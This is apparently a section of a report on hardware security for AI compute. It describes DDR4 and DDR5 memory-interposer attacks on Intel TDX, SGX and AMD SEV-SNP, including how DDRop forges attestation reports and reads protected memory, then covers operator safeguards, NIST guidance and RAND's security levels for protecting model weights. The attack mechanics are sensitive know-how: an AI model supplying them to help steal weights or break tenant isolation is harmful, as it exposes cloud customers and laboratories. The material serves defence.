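Two attacks that preceded TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted servers with the older DDR4 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes them as attacks on SGX, an Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. WireTap, by much the same team as TEE.fail, also built a dictionary of ciphertexts. Battering RAM redirected memory accesses so that two addresses led to the same place. It started doing this only after the server had booted, so it evaded the start-up check for such duplicates.

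A fourth attack followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 worth of parts to build an interposer that makes DDR5 memory discard selected writes. The processor later reads the old value, which still decrypts correctly because the encryption cannot check whether data is current.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
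| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Watches | Broke SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects accesses | Broke SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Watches | Took Intel's attestation key and customers' keys |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | Read protected memory and falsified reports on TDX |

DDRop is more practical than TEE.fail. Its board is small, takes minutes to install and works at the memory's full speed, while TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down. After one brief visit to install the board, the attacker can do everything else through software, but still needs control of the host.

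On TDX, the researchers discarded the writes that should have blanked a new page table. The old contents let their own virtual machine reach any part of main memory. In TDX's default mode, they could then switch another tenant's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and read its memory. They could also replace the recorded hash of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one. TDX has a stronger mode that blocks the debug-mode attack but not the hash replacement.

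When an attacker replaces the hash, a genuine key signs the false report. No key has been stolen, so Intel can't solve the problem by revoking a leaked one. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

Intel said in response to TEE.fail that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Both companies repeated this position after DDRop.

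NVIDIA's position is less consistent. Its white paper lists protection against "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on DDR memory, among its goals, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". An attack that hobbyists can carry out with second-hand equipment seems to count as basic. But NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect main memory, and neither company promises to stop interposers.

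The chipmakers openly acknowledge this limit, and their position is reasonable for some customers. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that the technology separates the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it and the one whose data it processes. A customer of a large cloud may trust the provider but worry about a dishonest remote administrator or an intruder who has taken over the host. Neither can install an interposer remotely. The provider also has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, so confidential computing adds real protection even if it cannot stop an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

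The reply is not enough for a customer who distrusts the machine's owner, because the owner can open the server at any time. This applies to a company renting from a small GPU provider it knows little about, to an AI developer that installs its weights in a client's data centre, and most clearly to blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues broke the protection of one such network, Secret, whose market value was $57 million.

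Customers of large clouds may also face attackers with physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and law enforcement agencies that compel a provider to cooperate. A company that uses confidential computing to keep its data from a foreign government should therefore not rely on the chipmakers' guarantees alone.

The hardware can't check its own surroundings, so newer schemes try to establish where it is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes how to prove which data centre a protected virtual machine is running in. Customers can also keep a list of individual processors known to be in secure buildings and refuse to send secrets to any others. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects are introducing both measures.

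These checks would stop someone from running a forged machine at home, but they don't protect against the staff of an approved data centre. The customer therefore has to trust the operator again, at least to keep the building secure. Avoiding this would require new processors whose memory encryption hides repeated values and detects when old values have been put back, without limiting protected memory to the small amount in Intel's PC design.

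## How operators and customers reduce the risk

Customers who can't inspect a rented server depend on how well its operator secures it. Suppose a GPU cloud buys a server with eight NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, rents it to a series of tenants for several years, and then disposes of it. The operator can keep out different attackers at each stage, but every measure takes time or money and fails to stop some attacks.

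### Buying the server and testing it on arrival

A careful operator buys from the manufacturer or an authorised dealer and requires the dealer's suppliers to meet the same security terms. It also gets the serial numbers directly from the manufacturer, so anyone who swaps a part in transit has to fake the number too. These measures work well against counterfeiters, who rely on buyers looking for a bargain, but do little against an intelligence agency that opens the parcel and adds a component, or against someone who altered the chip at the foundry. Authorised dealers may charge more and take longer to deliver.

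*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for AI laboratories that may have to withstand attacks by a state. It calls for laboratories to write security features into purchase contracts before the chipmaker finishes the design, because the chipmaker can't add them afterwards. An operator buying one server can't influence the chip's design, and it may be reluctant to send back scarce GPUs because a seal looks suspect. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST, warns that intense demand has left the supply chain for AI hardware concentrated and poorly secured.

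When the server arrives, the operator checks its parts against the order. It reads the firmware versions of the BMC, the GPU board's controller, the GPUs and the network cards, and compares the firmware hashes with the maker's published values, where these exist. It then installs current firmware, since the server may have spent months in a warehouse, replaces the factory passwords, and saves the results as a baseline for later checks.

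Altered firmware can report whatever version the owner expects, so testing what the hardware does is better than relying on the reported version. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that buyers test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation reports are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They also recommend X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests for critical parts.

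Inspecting only a sample of servers costs less but easily misses a targeted attack on one server. The operator can compare firmware on every machine, but X-raying every board would probably cost too much, and neither test is likely to find a well-hidden hardware trojan.

### A reviewed template and a separate management network

Engineers can easily make mistakes when they set up each server by hand, so the operator keeps a template that a second engineer has reviewed, and software applies it to every new machine. For this server, the template would turn on ECC and the IOMMU, give each tenant a virtual machine or the whole server, require a password for the job scheduler, and assign narrow service accounts. This mainly stops outsiders who look for an open port, and it also limits what a co-tenant can reach. However, a job with unusual needs has to wait for a review, which tempts engineers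 to bypass the template. The software also copies any mistake in the template to every machine.

Settings change after installation, for example when someone opens a port to debug a job and forgets to close it. A program can compare every machine and cloud account with a set of written rules, such as "no BMC may have a public address", and raise an alert or restore the approved setting. Restoring it automatically is faster but can break a running job. RAND recommends comparing settings frequently with a trusted reference configuration and enforcing policies through code instead of relying on staff to follow them. These checks can find only problems that someone has written a rule for. Few companies would have had a rule against giving a contractor Google's read-only Viewer role before researchers showed what it allowed.

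The BMC needs its own network, which neither tenants nor the internet can reach. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a NIST draft for scientific and AI clusters, recommends that administrators enter through an approved gateway, by a route that does not overlap with the users' route. The operator can buy separate switches and cables or divide its existing network in software. Dividing the network in software is much cheaper, but an error in one switch's settings can reconnect the two networks.

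A separate network stops outsiders and most co-tenants from contacting the BMC. It doesn't stop a bare-metal tenant from sending commands to the BMC from inside the server, so the operator also has to disable that internal channel. A separate network also doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over one BMC from attacking others. BMCs rarely need to contact each other, so the operator can allow each one to communicate only with the gateway.

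### Handing the server to the next tenant

How much the operator has to clean depends on what the last tenant could change. When a tenant leaves a virtual machine, the operator deletes the virtual disk, revokes the tenant's keys and clears the GPU. The draft by Guo and colleagues calls for clearing accelerators between users, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that a later tenant could otherwise read data left in GPU memory.

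A bare-metal tenant has had full control of the host, so its firmware is suspect too. A thorough handover then has six steps:

1. Disconnect the server from the tenant's network and revoke its keys.
2. Erase the disks, usually by destroying the key that encrypts them.
3. Cut the mains power, which clears main memory and GPU memory and restarts the BMC.
4. Rewrite the firmware of every component the tenant could have reached, including the GPU board's controller.
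5. Compare the firmware hashes and attestation reports with the baseline.
6. Apply the template again and release the server.

The fourth step would have removed the change Eclypsium left on IBM's server in its Cloudborne study. The main drawback of the whole process is idle time. If it takes 90 minutes, a server that changes hands once a week loses about 0.9% of its time, and one that changes hands daily loses about 6%. Operators can reduce this loss by putting short-term tenants in virtual machines and keeping bare metal for long leases.

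An implant that fakes a firmware update, as iLOBleed did, can survive the fourth step and go undetected in the fifth. Most providers could not have a technician read the BMC's storage chip directly at every handover, but they could do it for a random sample of servers and for any server that behaves oddly.

### Inventories, memory errors and logs

The operator needs an inventory of every component, with its serial number, firmware version and current tenant. When a maker announces a flaw, the operator can then find the affected machines in minutes. After GPUThor, OSG had to ask the sites in its network to list their GPU models and memory types, which a good inventory would already have included.

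Guo and colleagues warn in their draft that collecting this information with ordinary scanning tools may slow the cluster down or return wrong results, and they suggest scanning hardware when machines are idle. They add that, where machines are identical, scanning one for vulnerabilities may be enough. That is sensible for software that every machine loads from the same image, but it would miss an implant in one server's BMC, so firmware checks have to cover every server.

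OSG passed on NVIDIA's advice to watch for memory errors (both those ECC repaired and those it couldn't), unexpected GPU resets, and rows of memory that the GPU has replaced with spares. This monitoring is much more useful if the operator also records who was using the GPU, because errors that stay with one card as its tenants change suggest a failing card, while errors that follow one tenant from card to card suggest an attack.

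An alert after two unrepairable errors in a day would probably have exposed GPUThor long before it found suitable bit flips with ECC on. But the alert would not detect silent triple flips or timing leaks between tenants. The server in this example has high-bandwidth memory, against which no published GPU Rowhammer attack has worked, so most of its alerts will come from ageing or faulty parts.

Some faulty chips give wrong answers without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption. Guo and Tomlinson write that many defective chips pass the factory's tests. The operator can look for these chips by running calculations with known answers on idle GPUs, though this uses computing time the operator could sell. Google combines such screening with software checks and redundant hardware. These tests can find a broken chip, but they would miss a trojan that has not been triggered,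 because the chip would still give the right answers.

Logging everything would slow a large cluster and fill its storage. The draft by Guo and colleagues ranks the management network first for logging, then the machines where users log in, and storage and computing last. This order is reasonable for detecting a break-in, but a thief who copies weights may leave traces mainly in the storage logs. The operator should therefore record every read of the weights, even if it discards most other storage logs. RAND expects logs of all sensitive interactions at every one of its security levels except the lowest.

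### Patching and responding to a break-in

A training run can last for months, much longer than an urgent patch can safely wait. Guo and colleagues accept in their draft that such jobs need "special handling". One solution is for the operator to treat servers that need updates like servers that have failed, and move their jobs to other machines. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware failures in the largest AI data centres occur daily and sometimes hourly, so jobs there already have to save their progress and continue elsewhere.

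Suppose a job uses 100 servers, the operator has two spares, and each update takes an hour. By swapping in the spares, the operator can update two servers at a time and finish the whole cluster in 50 hours, which is within the three days that the US government allows its agencies for the most dangerous flaws. The operator has to pay for two expensive servers that usually sit idle, and each swap briefly interrupts the job. Patching protects against anyone who exploits known flaws, but it can't repair weaknesses such as Rowhammer or IPMI's login method.

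If an alert shows that someone added an administrator account to a server's BMC, the operator should disconnect the server from the network but leave it running, so that investigators can copy its memory and firmware. Rewriting the firmware immediately would restore service sooner but destroy evidence of what the intruder did. Meanwhile, the operator should revoke the credentials of every job that ran on the server, because a stolen token may work elsewhere. It should also change the password on any other BMC that used the same one, compare stored models with their saved hashes, and tell the affected tenants.

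Incident response limits the damage from any attacker, including insiders, but it can take a server out of service for days and requires people who can analyse firmware. RAND expects organisations to have procedures and money for a rapid response from its second security level upwards. Even a good investigation may not show whether anyone copied the weights if the logs don't cover the hours of the attack.

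### When to replace hardware and how to destroy it

An operator that decides in advance when to retire hardware is less likely to keep a doubtful GPU in service just because it is expensive. For example, it could decide to replace any GPU that has run out of spare memory rows, gives wrong results for calculations with known answers, or has firmware that nobody can verify, and to retire any server whose manufacturer has stopped fixing its firmware. Before replacing a card with many memory errors, the operator should check who was using it, because a Rowhammer attack can cause the same errors.

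Before disposing of a server, the operator has to erase the BMC's storage as well as the disks. BMCs store passwords in a recoverable form for IPMI, so the server's buyer could learn a password that still works on the operator's other machines. The operator also has to remove the server's processors and GPUs from any list of approved hardware, or their next owner could pass them off as hardware in a secure building. Shredding the boards is safest but gives up their resale value. That loss is justified for a laboratory guarding its model weights against a state, but most companies can erase the boards and sell them.

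### What a customer can ask for

A tenant can verify some of this work from inside the rented machine, but much of it remains a promise by the provider.

| Request | What the tenant can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Current firmware on the CPU and GPUs | An attestation report, with minimum versions | The BMC, the GPU switches and physical access |
| ECC on | The setting and the error counts, with a whole GPU | What the provider does about the errors |
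| No other tenants on the server | The type of server in the contract | What the previous tenant left in the firmware |
| A separate network for BMCs, and clean firmware at each handover | An independent auditor's report | Whether staff follow the procedure every time |
| Deadlines for patches and notice of break-ins | Versions and notices as they appear | Break-ins that the provider misses or hides |
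| Destruction of storage at disposal | A certificate that lists serial numbers | That the certificate is true |

A contract clause gives the provider a financial reason to do tedious security work and gives the customer a claim if the provider doesn't. The terms should also bind the provider's subcontractors, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend for hardware suppliers, because a GPU cloud may rent its building or servers from someone else. Small customers usually have to accept standard terms, but they can still ask several providers the same questions and choose the one that answers them.

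Guo and Tomlinson suggest that data centres could continuously share the results of their security checks with customers. This would be more useful than a yearly audit, although the results would come from the company that the customer is trying to check.

### What the official guidance requires

The main US guidance on firmware security is NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, Special Publication (SP) 800-193. Its three aims are to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover from them securely. The document is mostly for manufacturers, but a draft of it says that buyers can use it to guide purchases. According to AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, the guidelines cover management controllers, network controllers and GPUs as well as a server's start-up firmware.

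AMI, which makes BMC firmware, explains the three grades in the guidelines. A "Protected" machine guards its critical firmware but may be unable to restore it after an attack. A "Recoverable" machine can detect and repair damage, and a "Resilient" machine can do all three. The buyer of an eight-GPU server should ask for the top grade and a list of the components it covers. Even then, the protection depends on how well the manufacturer implements the design, as the gap in Supermicro's root of trust showed.

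SP 800-234 is for whoever runs the cluster. NIST published the final version in May 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). It starts from NIST's general rules for systems of moderate importance and adapts 60 of them to high-performance computing. The 2025 draft makes several concessions to speed. It acknowledges that encrypting traffic inside a cluster may be impractical, and it lets users who have logged in with a second factor move between machines without another check. These concessions suit a university cluster better than a public GPU cloud, and the draft says that systems shared by several tenants may need additional rules.

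The June 2023 advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA covers only BMCs. In announcing it, CISA (2023) said that organisations often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and network separation. The operator in this example could adopt all three measures without waiting for new hardware.

| Guidance | Mainly for | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
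| SP 800-193 | Manufacturers | Firmware that resists, detects and recovers from changes | How operators run their machines |
| SP 800-234 | Operators of large clusters | General security rules, 60 of them adapted | Special rules for clusters with many tenants |
| NSA and CISA, 2023 | Anyone with servers | Strong BMC credentials, updates, separate networks | The rest of the server |
| SP 800-239 (draft, July 2026) | Operators of AI data centres | Basic recommendations based on an analysis of threats | Buildings, suppliers and staff |

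A private GPU cloud has to follow these documents only if a contract or another rule requires it. Guo and Tomlinson write in their draft of SP 800-239 that AI data centres still lack established standards and best practices.

Many operators don't seem to follow even the simplest advice. The NSA (2023) quoted its technical director for cybersecurity, Neal Ziring, as saying that defences for BMCs are "frequently overlooked". Three years later, researchers were still finding BMCs with factory passwords and rented GPUs with ECC off. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that laboratories sometimes still had weights on researchers' laptops.

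These examples show gaps, but not how common good practice is or whether it reduces break-ins. Measuring the effect on break-ins would require comparing incidents at similar clusters with and without a given safeguard, and providers have little reason to publish the figures. Laboratory tests give better evidence for individual safeguards. For example, ECC stopped every GPU Rowhammer attack published before GPUThor. For whole security programmes, RAND relied on expert judgement, including interviews with 32 experts.

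### From a small team to a laboratory facing a state

RAND's five security levels describe what a system needs to withstand increasingly capable attackers. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, a cloud provider's data centres | None specified |
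| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights, software that limits copying | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware | 8 |

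A team of five engineers might rent the eight-GPU server to adapt an openly available model to their clients' documents. Anyone can already download the original weights, so the team mainly needs to protect the documents and the adapted model. SL2 is a sensible target. The team needs multifactor authentication, service accounts with narrow permissions, a private network and current software, and it needs to keep copies off laptops. RAND advises organisations at the lowest level to use existing security products, because home-made ones are likely to add more flaws than they fix. The team can do most of this in a few weeks. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so the team still has to trust the provider's staff.

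A laboratory protecting its most capable model from a state faces a much harder task. Thiergart and colleagues, whose SL5 Task Force is separate from RAND but uses its security levels, assume an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. In their draft, the laboratory disconnects its network from the outside world and puts every machine that uses the model's weights in a "weight enclave", a further isolated network within a single building. Two encryption devices from different makers protect each link between buildings, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

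The enclave's last line of defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, which works because weights are much larger than a model's answers. The time needed to steal them is

time = size of the weights / outgoing speed

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and outgoing data is limited to 100 kilobytes per second, copying the weights out would take about 230 days, even if the thief had the whole connection. That limit still allows about 25,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes each. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. These figures support the first view when a model produces only text for internal use, but compressing the weights would shorten the theft, and a service with millions of users would need a much higher limit.

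The drawbacks go well beyond hardware. Data too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks, which Thiergart and colleagues admit may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Current chips are inadequate too, because memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on the CPU's protection, which physical attacks have already broken.

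In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, so they would have to order buildings and chips years earlier. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme for the same goal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five security levels to the research ideas behind a model and lists 44 ways to steal them. Limiting outgoing data does little to protect an idea that someone can explain in a short conversation.
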